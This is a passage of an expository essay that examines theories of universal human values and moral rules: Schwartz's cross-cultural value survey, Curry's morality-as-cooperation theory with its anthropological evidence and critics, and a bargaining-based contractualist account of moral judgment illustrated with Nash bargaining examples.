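Between 1988 and 1993, Schwartz and his collaborators surveyed 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Of these samples, 41 were of schoolteachers, 42 of university students, 12 of adults in mixed occupations and two of adolescents. Respondents rated 56 specific values, such as wealth, forgiveness and an exciting life, as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from 7 (supreme importance) to 0 (no importance), with −1 for anything opposed to their values. Schwartz had assigned 52 of the values to his ten types in advance. He included the other four to look for a possible eleventh type, spirituality.

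To test the theory, Schwartz looked at which ratings went together, not at which were highest. If people who care more about an exciting life also tend to care more about a varied life, the two values probably express the same goal. For each sample, a computer program plotted the values as points on a flat map, placing two values closer together the more strongly their ratings were correlated. Schwartz then tried to divide the map into regions, one for each type. He generally accepted a region as confirming a type if he had judged beforehand that at least 70 per cent of the values in it could express that type's goal.

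All ten types had their own regions in 29 per cent of the samples. In another 39 per cent, eight did and the other two were mixed together. Most of the mixing was between neighbours on the circle, which Schwartz had expected because he thinks that values blend into one another and that the boundaries between types are partly a matter of convenience. If we also count regions shared by two neighbours, all ten types appeared in 84 per cent of the samples and at least eight in 98 per cent. Achievement had its own region most often, in 94 per cent of samples, and conformity least often, in 60 per cent.

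The two broad conflicts were more reliable. Openness to change was opposite conservation in 96 of the 97 samples, and self-enhancement was opposite self-transcendence in 94. To check the order of all ten types, Schwartz counted the swaps of neighbouring regions needed to turn the observed circle into the predicted one. (Moving tradition behind conformity counted as half a swap.) Ten samples matched perfectly, and the median was 1.7 swaps. In all but one sample, the match was better than would be likely by chance. The match was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America.

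This is strong evidence that people in many countries distinguish roughly these goals and experience roughly these conflicts. The method gives the researcher some freedom, since he draws the boundaries after seeing the map. But Schwartz had at least two judges look for groupings he had not predicted, and he encouraged local researchers to add values they thought were missing. Nearly all the additions, such as chastity in the tradition region, appeared where the theory would place them. The exception was a group of four values about good citizenship, which formed a separate region among Polish teachers but not among Polish students.

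However, the test doesn't show that the three requirements produced the values. Everyone in Schwartz's samples had a body, dealt with other people and belonged to a group, so he couldn't compare them with people who didn't have these requirements. Sorg and colleagues could show that a limit on planning made curiosity useful because they could also simulate a bird without that limit.

### Universalism and spirituality

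Such a comparison might be possible for universalism. Schwartz notes that group survival leads to this value only when people meet outsiders, recognise that their groups depend on one another, and become aware that natural resources are scarce. An isolated group with plenty of land should therefore show little universalism. Schwartz and Bardi add that concern for outsiders might even threaten a group's solidarity during a conflict. So one of the ten supposedly universal values depends on circumstances that some human groups may never have been in.

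The 1994 samples can't settle the matter. Universalism had its own region or shared one with a neighbouring value in every sample, but Schwartz acknowledges that he tested only contemporary literate cultures. Most of his respondents were teachers and students in large cities, where people deal with strangers every day.

Later studies included some people with less schooling. Schwartz and Bardi concede that rating abstract words on a numerical scale does not suit part of the world's population. In six of their 123 samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, they found the two broad conflicts but could not tell several of the ten types apart. In *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues tried a less abstract questionnaire, in which respondents read descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to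 them. They used it with representative samples of 3,210 South Africans and 5,867 Italians, and with Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14, and found a structure similar to the predicted one. Long schooling doesn't seem to be necessary for the broad structure to appear. In *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood*, 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries answered a survey based on pictures, and their answers already showed the broad structure typical of adults.

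Other results are less favourable. Tevrüz, Turgut and Çinko (2015), in *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values*, gave 593 students in Istanbul ten of Schwartz's items and 23 work and achievement goals developed in Turkey. The values again formed a circle, but the expected conflict with openness to change did not appear. Strack and Dobewall examined survey data from 33 countries and found that the circle fits less well in the less developed European societies. None of these researchers studied a small-scale society with little outside contact, such as a group of foragers. Such a society would be the best place to test whether people without the conditions for universalism also lack the value.

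The derivation may leave out spirituality. The goal of finding meaning in life fits Schwartz's definition of a value, but he doubted that it follows from any of the three requirements, so he thought it might not be a distinct type in every culture. The data supported this. Even when he required a region to contain only three of five relevant values, spirituality had a region in just 42 per cent of the samples. In the other samples, these values were scattered. For example, a spiritual life most often appeared with benevolence, and detachment from worldly concerns with tradition.

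Schwartz regards this as support for his theory, since the evidence that confirmed the ten types also allowed him to reject an eleventh. This is a fair point, but the result shows only that people in different cultures don't group these values in the same way. A monk and a physicist may both devote their lives to finding meaning and have such different ideas of it that their ratings have little in common. The value at the centre of each life might still have no source in the three requirements. One could add a fourth requirement, such as coming to terms with death, but adding a requirement whenever a value lacks a source would allow any list of values to be derived.

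### Why the list does not settle anyone's priorities

Even if Schwartz's list is complete, it doesn't determine how a person ranks the values on it. Suppose Ana puts self-direction first and conformity last, while Ben does the opposite. Schwartz can derive both values and explain why Ana and Ben each find it hard to pursue them together. But Ana and Ben both live under all three requirements, so the requirements can't explain why they rank the two values differently.

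Schwartz and Bardi tried to derive an average ranking of the values. They compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries with teachers from 56 countries and students from 54. On average, people in all three sets rated benevolence highest and power lowest, with self-direction and universalism just below benevolence. The rankings in some 83 per cent of the samples correlated at least .80 with this average. Schwartz and Bardi propose that societies need, above all, cooperation within families and other close groups. Next they need people motivated to work and solve problems, and after that some satisfaction of people's own desires. Benevolence directly supports cooperation, whereas people who pursue power often harm or exploit others.

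They call the explanation tentative, and they worked it out after seeing the ranking. The same three needs could probably explain several other rankings. Achievement ranked in the middle, which they suggest is a compromise between its benefits and its harm to the group. If it had ranked near the top, one could have pointed to the productive work it motivates. They explain the high rank of self-direction partly by saying that it helps the group solve problems, although Schwartz did not list group survival among the sources of self-direction in 1994.

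The average ranking also doesn't hold everywhere. In all the black African samples, and among students in Fiji and the Philippines, people rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Schwartz and Bardi suspect that large households are part of the reason, at least in Africa. Even where the rankings are similar, the weights can differ widely. Compared with the international average, 149 teachers in Singapore gave much more weight to security, conformity and tradition, and much less to self-direction. Students at five American universities gave much more weight to achievement and much less to universalism.

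### Differences within and between countries

People's values differ more within countries than between them. Researchers measure this by dividing the variance, a measure of how widely people's ratings are spread around the average, into a part between countries and a part within them. Differences between countries would account for all of the variance if everyone within each country agreed, and for none of it if every country had the same average.

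Fischer and Schwartz based their finding of broad agreement between countries on three sets of data, each of which measured values differently: the survey of 62 countries, ratings by 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and ratings by representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries. They also checked whether how people answered could have hidden larger differences between countries. For example, someone in a very obedient country might compare herself with her neighbours and call herself only moderately obedient. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out this explanation, along with general habits such as giving everything a high rating.

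*Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* describes nationality's share of the variance in earlier work as small to moderate. It uses personality as a benchmark for such shares because few people think that culture determines personality. Among 144,857 workers from 31 language groups, differences between the groups accounted for 7 to 17 per cent of the variance in values and 3 to 12 per cent in personality traits. The shares for values were not significantly larger than those for personality. The remaining 83 to 93 per cent of the variance in values was among people who speak the same language.

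Suppose that differences between countries account for 10 per cent of the variance in how people rate conformity, and that the ratings follow a bell curve. Suppose also that one country's average is one standard deviation of the country averages above the international average, and another's is one standard deviation below it. If we pick one person at random from each, the person from the less conformist country will give conformity the higher rating about 32 per cent of the time. Knowing where someone comes from therefore helps only a little in predicting her values.

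Some of the variance within countries is measurement noise, because two people who care equally about conformity may still choose different numbers on the scale. People in the same country therefore disagree somewhat less than these percentages suggest.

The share of variance that lies between countries also depends on the subject. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) analysed answers to 243 survey questions from 87,882 people in 59 countries. The share was typically about 31 per cent for questions about sexuality and 26 per cent for religion, but only 9 per cent for science and technology. It never exceeded half, even on the subjects where countries differed most.

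Many of these questions are about particular issues, such as what sexual conduct is acceptable, rather than broad values. The results suggest that countries can agree on a value and still differ over what it requires. For instance, people nearly everywhere said that family was important, though cultures assign different roles to its members. Palikot and colleagues offer a possible reason, one of three hypotheses they formed after seeing the data. Children can't survive without someone to care for them, so a culture is unlikely not to value family, but families can take many forms. If so, a shared constraint explains the agreement without determining which form families take. The larger task is to explain why people in the same country differ, and an explanation that applies to whole countries, such as their climate or history, would not account for most of that variation.

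### Whether Schwartz predicted the list

The history of the theory suggests that Schwartz at least partly fitted the derivation to the list. The eight types of 1987 were enjoyment, security, social power, achievement, self-direction, prosocial values, restrictive conformity and maturity. Schwartz and Bilsky tested them on 455 Israelis and 331 Germans, using a list of 36 values that the psychologist Milton Rokeach had compiled from earlier literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits. In *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values*, they found seven of the eight types in five more places, including Hong Kong and Finland. By 1992 Schwartz had ten types, but the three requirements had stayed the same. Stimulation, tradition and universalism were new, and maturity was no longer a separate type.

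The number ten has no special standing. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* explains that if values form a continuum, it can be divided into any number of parts, and that a later version of the theory has 19. The types are no more arbitrary than the colours of a rainbow, which people can count as six or seven. But a derivation compatible with eight, ten or 19 types can't explain why there should be ten.

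Schwartz also had a good deal of evidence about people's values before he settled on the list. He says he drew on an earlier statistical analysis of values in developing the theory. He and Bardi report that the items in his survey came from existing questionnaires, the research literature and the texts of major religions. He also changed the circle when the early maps placed tradition further from the centre than conformity, contrary to an earlier version.

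Revising a theory to fit the evidence is legitimate if one then tests it on new evidence, as Schwartz did. His prototype, an averaged map, came from the first 36 samples, and most of the other 61 also fitted the theory reasonably well. He correctly predicted that people in further countries would distinguish these types and experience these conflicts. But he did not predict the list from the requirements alone. Someone who knew only that people have bodies, need to coordinate and depend on groups would be unlikely to arrive at exactly these ten values. She might well list beauty and equality separately, for example, whereas Schwartz puts both under universalism.

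The three requirements also don't seem to rule out any widespread value. Schwartz says that virtually every item in earlier lists of values fits into one of his ten types, which suggests that his list is complete but also that the requirements exclude very little. If surveys had shown that people everywhere treat revenge as a guiding principle, one could have derived that too, from a group's need to deter attackers. The derivation also doesn't justify the values. Schwartz derives power in the same way as benevolence, so someone who cares only about power would find no reason in the argument to change his mind.

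## Seven moral rules derived from problems of cooperation

Schwartz counted the need to coordinate as a single requirement of human life. The Oxford researcher Oliver Scott Curry instead derives a moral rule from each of seven problems of cooperation. According to his theory, morality as cooperation, morals are evolved or invented solutions to the recurring problems of living together. The theory covers less than Schwartz's because it deals with moral rules and not with values such as pleasure or achievement. But it is more precise, because biologists and game theorists had already analysed each problem mathematically.

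In all seven problems, both sides can come out ahead, unlike in poker, where one player wins what another loses. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, describe them roughly as follows:

| Problem | Solution | Moral rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives carry copies of the same genes | Help them if the genes gain more than they lose | Family values |
| People gain by acting together but don't know what the others will do | Conventions, leaders, badges of membership | Group loyalty |
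| People can accept a favour and give nothing back | Help those who help, and punish cheats | Reciprocity |
| Rivals may injure each other in a fight | Display strength | Bravery |
| Rivals may injure each other in a fight | Give way to the stronger | Respect |
| Rivals want something they can divide | Split it, equally if they are equally powerful | Fairness |
| Rivals want something that one of them already holds | Leave it with the holder | Property rights |

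The choice between two rest days was a coordination problem, the kind from which Curry and colleagues derive group loyalty. They count following local conventions as a form of loyalty, so they would expect people in both towns to approve of keeping their own town's rest day.

Reciprocity solves a different problem. Suppose Ana and Ben can each help with the other's harvest, and each time one helps, the helper loses 1 point and the other person gains 3. If they will meet only once, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both helped than if both refused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If they will meet for ten harvests, Ana can help the first time and then copy Ben's previous choice. Ben then gets 20 points in total if he always helps and only 3 if he always refuses.

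The remaining rules settle conflicts. Two rivals can avoid a damaging fight if each shows how strong he is and the weaker one gives way, so Curry derives both bravery and deference from such contests. If the rivals can divide what they want, they face a bargaining problem, which the mathematician John Nash formalised in 1950.

The derivation of property rights shows a limit of the method. Suppose two people want a field worth 2. If both fight, injuries leave each with −1 on average. If both hold back, they share the field and get 1 each. If only one fights, he gets the whole field and the other gets nothing. Where everyone expects holders to fight and newcomers to yield, a newcomer who fights drops from 0 to −1 and a holder who yields drops from 2 to 1, so nobody gains by changing. The opposite custom, in which holders yield to newcomers, is an equilibrium for the same reason. The game explains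 why people need some rule about possession, but explaining why the rule favours the holder requires a further consideration, such as the trouble it would cause if a field changed hands whenever a newcomer arrived.

### Hamilton's rule

Family values come from a model by the biologist W. D. Hamilton. A gene that makes people help their relatives can spread even if helping is bad for the helper, because the relatives may carry the same gene. Hamilton's rule gives the condition for this:

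> *r* × *b* > *c*

- *r* is relatedness, the chance that the relative has inherited a copy of the same gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.
- *b* is the benefit, measured in extra children for the relative.
- *c* is the cost, measured in children the helper goes without.

Suppose Ana carries a rare gene that makes her help her brother. Helping means she has one child fewer, but he has three more. Each child of a carrier has a 1/2 chance of inheriting the gene, so Ana's sacrifice removes half a copy on average. Her brother has a 1/2 chance of being a carrier, so his three extra children add an average of 3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or three quarters of a copy. The gene will therefore tend to spread. Hamilton's rule gives the same answer, because the siblings' relatedness (1/2) times his three extra children is 1.5, which is more than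 the one child she gives up.

If Ana made the same sacrifice for a cousin, the cousin's three extra children would add only 3 × 1/8 × 1/2, or about a fifth of a copy, and the gene would become less common. The gene would spread only if her sacrifice let the cousin have more than eight extra children.

This derivation accounts well for a tendency to help close relatives, but less well for a moral rule that people should. Hamilton's rule can explain why Ana helps her brother, since she shares genes with his children. It doesn't explain why an unrelated neighbour may well praise her for helping and think badly of her if she refuses. Curry and colleagues hold that the mechanisms that lead people to cooperate also provide the standards by which they judge others. This is easy to believe for reciprocity, since anyone may one day have to deal with a cheat. The claim needs a further argument for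 family values, perhaps that neighbours would otherwise have to look after the brother themselves.

In one of four comments published with the paper, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban give evidence that people's willingness to help kin does not always match their moral judgments. People say they would be more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, as one would expect if they cared about how many of their siblings survive. Yet they judge the two killings equally wrong. Curry and colleagues reply that evolved morals should work like simple rules rather than calculations of consequences.

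Another commentator, the psychologist Paul Bloom, asks why people regard cooperation as virtuous and not just as pleasant, like ice cream. Rats and dogs also cooperate, and presumably have no idea of right and wrong, so the need to cooperate can't be enough to produce morality. Griffiths's three limits had the same problem, because trout share them. Curry and colleagues answer that moral demands feel external because they are external, since other people impose them and some things promote cooperation whether anyone likes it or not. That may explain why duties feel different from tastes, but dogs also face demands from other dogs, so it doesn't explain why people have morality and dogs presumably don't.

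In a third comment, the economist Herbert Gintis suggests that other animals live by social rules set by their genes, whereas people make up their own rules and change them. To live by such rules, he argues, people need a moral sense, which makes them ashamed of breaking a rule and willing to punish others even when they lose by it. He thinks hunting weapons helped, because they made it easy for a group to punish even its strongest member. If he is right, problems of cooperation produce morality only in a species that can invent rules, and such a species may well invent different ones in different places.

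### The records of 60 societies

Curry and colleagues predicted that people everywhere would regard all seven kinds of behaviour as good. To test this, they used the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of anthropologists' descriptions of hundreds of societies. They chose a standard sample of 60, from hunter-gatherers to large agricultural societies, across six world regions. The archive held at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained anthropologist had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

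They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics, norms and related subjects from 603 sources, the oldest dating from 1704. Curry and Mullins read them all and noted whether each one described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They found 1,426 that seemed relevant, and a third coder who did not know the hypothesis then read those. The coders made the same decision in 87 per cent of cases and resolved the rest by discussion. In the end, 761 paragraphs yielded 962 moral verdicts, and 961 of them were favourable:

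| Behaviour | Favourable verdicts | Societies, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 |
| Helping family | 214 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 |

The exception came from Chuuk, an island group in Micronesia, where an anthropologist reported that "to steal openly from others is admirable" because it shows dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk describe people there approving of respect for property. Curry and colleagues suggest that in this case one form of cooperation, respect for property, gave way to another, the display of strength.

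This is good evidence that few societies condemn loyalty, courage or honesty about property as such. But the score of 961 out of 962 is less surprising than it looks, because the coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. According to a supplement by Curry and colleagues, the searches also used words that already express disapproval, such as "betray", "thief" and "coward". If people take things without meeting disapproval, an anthropologist may not call them thieves, so the searches could miss the case. However, the searches also included words such as "vice" and "immoral", and they did find one exception, Chuuk.

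The evidence is also much thinner for some rules than for others. When a society had no favourable verdict on a rule, it was usually because its records did not cover that rule, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the rules. The table therefore probably understates how common the rules are. But the evidence on fairness comes from only nine societies. Even if a quarter of all societies disapproved of dividing disputed resources, a random sample of nine would include none of them about one time in 13.

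Fairness was rare partly because the coders counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute. The third coder at first included sharing in general, which people in the records often praised. Curry and Mullins excluded it because they usually could not tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or anyone at all.

### Later tests

Because reading by hand is slow, Curry and his colleagues Mark Alfano and Marc Cheong (2024) used software for the rest of the archive. According to the Morality-as-Cooperation Lab's *About the Lab*, they built a dictionary of words for the seven rules and had a program search for them in the records of another 196 societies, bringing the total to 256. They again found most of the rules in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of getting food. The larger sample makes it less likely that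 the first 60 societies were unusual, but counting words is a less reliable way than human reading to tell whether people approve of what a passage describes.

Other tests use a questionnaire that asks how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and also asks for moral judgments. If there are seven separate problems of cooperation, and each can matter more to some people than to others, people's answers should vary in seven partly independent ways. Someone might care a great deal about family and very little about property, for example. *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* reports that in Curry's original study only the part about relevance fitted the theory well. *Mapping Moral Dimensions in Italy* (Frisari, Kosic and Vecchione, 2026) found that both parts fitted seven factors in Italy.

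These results support the division into seven, at least in some countries. They don't show that the values come from cooperation, just as Schwartz's maps didn't show that his three requirements had produced ten values. A questionnaire written around seven subjects is quite likely to produce seven groups of answers wherever people's views come from.

### Care, purity and sex

The main rival theory, moral foundations theory, traces morality to evolved concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt developed it with several colleagues. *Less Is Moral (2026)* calls the two theories largely complementary, because loyalty and authority appear in both and Curry adds family, heroism and property.

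Curry and colleagues see more of a conflict. They say Haidt's list lumps reciprocity together with fairness, although the first solves a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the second a bargaining problem. They think care is too general to be a separate kind of morality, since people care for a child, a friend and a stranger for different reasons. And they see no connection between purity and cooperation. They also object that Haidt had no principle for deciding what belongs on the list, whereas they can use game theory to find further kinds of cooperation.

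Haidt's five-part structure did not hold up in a study of 27 countries, according to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*. A revised questionnaire from 2023 divides fairness into equality and proportionality. But this doesn't show that Curry was right to leave out care and purity. Among 1,099 people in Turkey, the revised version accounted for more of the variation in related attitudes and behaviour than Curry's theory did.

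Care is hard to leave out because not hurting people is one of the most obvious moral rules. Bloom points out that anyone who punches a stranger in the face will have a lot to answer for in any community in the world. Curry and colleagues reply that people judge harm by its effect on cooperation. They condemn an unprovoked attack, approve of punishment and self-defence, and are often neutral about harm in open competition. This explains why people excuse some harms, but not why they would object to someone torturing a stray cat, which isn't a partner in any cooperation.

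*Separate and unequal* (Adams, Ybarra and Schwabe, 2026) gives another reason to take the value of care seriously. In its first experiment, 60 Americans judged the character of men from one-sentence descriptions, such as "Paul respected someone else's property." The descriptions covered seven kinds of behaviour drawn from Curry's theory and a theory of social relationships. Participants drew the strongest conclusions about a man's character from how he treated property and from whether he showed equal kindness and compassion to everyone. The second is closer to care than to anything on Curry's list.

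Purity raises similar problems. Curry and colleagues predict that people will moralise disgust only when this helps them cooperate, for instance by getting everyone to dispose of corpses safely. Nobody thinks it immoral to leave rotten food uneaten. But Bloom notes that people everywhere also moralise sex, including acts that don't seem to affect anyone else. He says that people's outrage at a man who has sex with a pig has little to do with whether the man is a good cooperator.

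In reply, Curry and colleagues propose explanations of sexual morality based on all seven rules. For example, infidelity breaks an exchange, and pursuing someone else's partner resembles theft. They suggest that bestiality and masturbation are signs that a man can't attract a mate, and so are the opposite of a heroic display. The first two explanations are plausible. The last is much less plausible, because people usually pity a man who can't attract a mate, and this explanation doesn't account for why they would punish him.

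Smith and Kurzban raise the Indian taboo on killing cows, which they say has left both people and cattle to starve. Curry and colleagues reply that Hindus may regard the cow as a mother, a badge of group identity, a benefactor who deserves gratitude or a sign of wealth. Any of these might be true, but with so many possible explanations, it is hard to think of a taboo the theory could not accommodate. Nor could anyone have used them to predict that the protected animal would be the cow.

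The lab itself lists sympathy, honesty, purity and liberty as values the theory has yet to explain, and asks whether there may be more to morality than cooperation.

### What could refute the theory

Bloom asks what evidence would count against the theory. Some utilitarians deny that family ties have special moral weight, and anarchists reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues respond that their survey looked for such views and found none, so the views are probably unusual. They suggest several possible explanations for why some people hold them, including that utilitarians may have few family commitments. This answer is reasonable if the theory is about what most people in a society believe, in which case a society of anarchists would still be a counterexample.

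A bigger difficulty is that the theory allows people to condemn cooperation when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation. Curry and colleagues give the example of thieves who loyally rob a bank together. People may also admire an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime. Both judgments make sense, but the theory needs a way to measure which cooperation is larger before anyone knows how people will judge the case. Without it, one can explain any exception by finding something else that people were cooperating on. For instance, an islander who steals openly is not obviously serving a larger cooperation than the neighbours who leave each other's things alone.

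Smith and Kurzban apply the idea to the thought experiment in which someone can kill one person to save five. They argue that saving five lives is the larger form of cooperation, yet people condemn the killing. Here too, Curry and colleagues say that morals are simple rules that don't weigh outcomes. But if people weigh cooperation when they judge the bank robbers and follow a fixed rule when they judge the killing, the theory should specify when people do each.

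The theory also risks being true by definition. Wong, in the fourth comment, objects that morality includes ideals of a worthwhile life as well as rules for getting along. Confucians, for example, admire a ritual partly for how gracefully people perform it. Curry and colleagues answer that people have many values, but only the cooperative ones are moral. If "moral" means "cooperative", however, no survey could find a moral value unrelated to cooperation. The claim can be tested only if researchers first identify moral rules in some other way, such as by asking people what they feel guilty about or would punish.

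The best test would be to measure how people in various societies need to cooperate and then predict which rules they care about most. Curry and colleagues propose this test and suggest measures such as family size, mobility, reliance on trade and the frequency of war, but they could not run it because their own data recorded only whether a rule was present. Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, did something similar with the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. In groups that used money and traded with other communities, stories gave more prominence to trust and to moral values that apply to everyone. This is roughly what one would expect if people who depend on strangers need rules for dealing with them, and the absence of such a pattern would have counted against the theory.

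### The same rules with different priorities

Even if people everywhere praise all seven rules, they may rank them differently. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the wider group in some societies and after it in others. Their records included 18 further conflicts between two of the rules, half of them between family and group. Wong gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi later held that a son should follow what is right and not his father. Both could endorse family loyalty and respect for property, so a survey of which rules people praise would not show their disagreement.

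The categories sometimes hide moral differences between cultures. Curry and colleagues counted both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises as reciprocity. This has some basis in game theory, because Ana's strategy at harvest time is also to punish Ben for refusing to help and forgive him as soon as he helps again. But people who think honour requires a killing and people who think decency requires forgiveness would both count as supporting the same universal rule. An earlier study found that 48 of 80 cultures prescribe revenge, so cultures seem to differ on this.

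The rules may also protect different people. For property, the coders looked for a rule against stealing "from your group at least". A society that forbids theft among its members but regularly raids its neighbours would therefore count as evidence for the rule, as would one that forbids all theft. The survey also did not cover who could own what, which varied considerably, and in some places people could own other people.

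Countries also differ less over cooperation than over sex. In a study of about 90 countries summarised in the supplement, differences between countries accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in views on cooperative matters such as lying, but 22 per cent on sexual and reproductive matters such as homosexuality. So the theory seems to work best for the part of morality on which countries differ least. The supplement also shows that some well-known cultural differences are small. In the comparison of Eastern and Western participants that Bentahila and colleagues discuss, the gap was only 0.08 standard deviations for loyalty and 0.06 for purity.

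Curry and colleagues predict that priorities will depend on which kinds of cooperation bring the most benefit, and this could apply to individuals as well as societies. In an experiment that Smith and Kurzban describe, two people earned money together, but one did three times as much work as the other. The one who worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split fairer. Smith and Kurzban take this as evidence that people use morality to serve themselves. Curry and colleagues accept the finding and say the theory predicts it, because there is often more than one way to cooperate and people prefer the one that benefits them most. But the need to cooperate only gives the two workers a reason to agree on some division, and doesn't determine which one.

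## Moral rules as shortcuts to agreement

Bargaining theory predicts which division the two workers would settle on, given what each wants and what each would have without an agreement. Levine, Chater and colleagues build a theory of moral judgment on this idea in *Resource-rational contractualism*. Contractualism is a family of moral theories according to which right conduct is whatever people would agree to under suitable conditions. Philosophers usually offer it as an account of how people ought to act, but Levine and colleagues use it to explain how people actually tell right from wrong.

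Levine and colleagues argue that the ideal way to settle a conflict of interests is for everyone affected to negotiate. But nobody has time to negotiate every favour and every place in a queue, so people rely on moral rules and on rough estimates of who will gain and lose. These usually lead to about the same result with much less effort. The theory is resource-rational in Lieder and Griffiths's sense, except that it counts the effort of talking as well as thinking. Of his seven rules, Curry derives only fairness from bargaining. Levine and colleagues think bargaining also explains much about property, promises and the special care people owe to those close to them.

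### What bargainers would agree to

A fallback is what a person gets if there is no agreement, and a gain is whatever an agreement adds to it. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that makes the product of the gains as large as possible:

> max over *x* of (*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂)

- *x* is a possible agreement that leaves neither person worse off than the fallback.
- *u*₁(*x*) and *u*₂(*x*) are its utilities to the first and second person.
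- *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the utilities of their fallbacks.

Levine and colleagues illustrate the solution with ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to the other. Call them Ana and Ben, and suppose that neither gets anything unless they agree:

| Tokens for Ana | Tokens for Ben | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $0 | $20 | **20** | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | $3 | $14 | 17 | 42 |
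| 5 | 5 | $5 | $10 | 15 | **50** |
| 7 | 3 | $7 | $6 | 13 | 42 |
| 10 | 0 | $10 | $0 | 10 | 0 |

A utilitarian who wanted the largest total would give Ben everything. Ana would gain nothing, so she would have no reason to agree, and the product of their gains would be zero. The Nash solution gives them five tokens each. Levine and colleagues think this is probably closer to what most people consider fair, and they cite experiments in which people dividing resources came close to the Nash solution and called the result fair.

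The Nash solution isn't the only reasonable candidate. Someone who thinks Ana and Ben should end up with equal amounts of money would give Ana about two thirds of the tokens, so that each gets roughly $6.67. The Nash solution ignores that a token is worth twice as much to Ben. Doubling all of one person's utilities doubles every product in the table, so the same agreement still has the highest product. This avoids having to compare Ana's satisfaction with Ben's, but it also means that greater need doesn't automatically earn a larger share. Levine and colleagues say that a large person would get more food than a small one. That is true only if the small person fills up sooner, so that extra food benefits them less and less.

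Fallbacks make a big difference. Suppose Ana and Ben are now dividing $10 in cash, and Ben can get $4 elsewhere if they don't agree, while Ana can get nothing. An even split gives Ana a gain of $5 but Ben a gain of only $1, for a product of 5. If Ana gets $3 and Ben gets $7, each gains $3, and the product is 9, the highest possible. With money, the solution is always to give both people their fallbacks and split the rest evenly:

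| Ana's fallback | Ben's fallback | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
| $0 | $4 | $3 | $7 |
| $4 | $0 | $7 | $3 |
| $4 | $4 | $5 | $5 |
| $0 | $8 | $1 | $9 |

### How much diversity the theory can absorb

Suppose that tenants in two valleys share their harvests with landowners, who get nothing if the land lies idle. In one valley, a tenant who walks away can earn the equivalent of four sacks of grain in town. In the other, he would earn nothing. For a harvest of ten sacks, the Nash solution gives the tenant seven in the first valley and five in the second. Over time each share may become the local custom, and people in each valley may think the other custom unjust, even though they all want grain and reason in the same way. The theory can therefore explain some differences in how people apply a value such as fairness without assuming that they started with different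 values. It can also explain such differences between two people in the same valley, if one has a trade to go back to and the other doesn't.

The game theorist Ken Binmore allows for another kind of variation, in how cultures compare one person's gains with another's. As Le Pargneux (2025) explains in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of this field, Binmore thinks people everywhere judge fairness by working out what they would agree to if they didn't know which of the parties they would be. This requires comparing the parties' gains, and he thinks each culture has its own standards for doing so. The standards depend on things like need, effort and status, and he says they reflect "the historical accidents frozen into the power structure" of a society.

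The theory has so many inputs that it can fit a great deal of diversity, perhaps too much. For any division of $10 that gives something to both people, some fallbacks make it the Nash solution. If tenants in a third valley get only three sacks out of ten, one can suppose that the landowners there have another use for their land worth four sacks. This explains the custom only if the landowners do have such a use, so a researcher has to measure the fallbacks before looking at the custom.

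The formula also doesn't always pick out a single agreement. If Friday and Sunday are equally good as a shared rest day, their products are equal too, and the choice between them depends on history. Unlike the earlier game, bargaining can explain how a town moves from a worse rest day to a better one, since everyone gains if they agree to switch together.

Most importantly, the theory takes people's interests as given. Levine and colleagues start from people who have different goals, which often include the welfare of family and friends, and ask how they will settle their conflicts. Suppose two families live beside a river. If both want fish, they may agree to limit the catch. If one family regards the river as sacred and wants nobody to fish there, they will reach a different agreement, but the formula doesn't explain why that family regards the river as sacred. The formula for choosing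 how much to think had the same gap, because it took the utility function as given. The theory is best suited to explaining rules about how people with different values should treat one another, and a separate theory is needed to explain where those values come from.

### Two ways to save effort

People can save effort on the process of reaching an agreement. They can imagine a negotiation that never takes place, or reuse the result of an earlier one. They can also save effort on the terms, by agreeing on something that covers many cases at once. One option is to settle how much each person's welfare will count, and another is to settle which actions are allowed. Levine and colleagues combine these into nine methods:

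| | Really negotiate | Imagine negotiating | Reuse an earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This case only** | Ask a colleague for one of her granola bars | Guess whether she would say yes | Take one because she said yes yesterday |
| **How much each person's welfare counts** | A health agency debates how to weigh patients' needs | Ask whether she would feel that you undervalue her | Cut a cake on the understanding that each child's wishes count equally |
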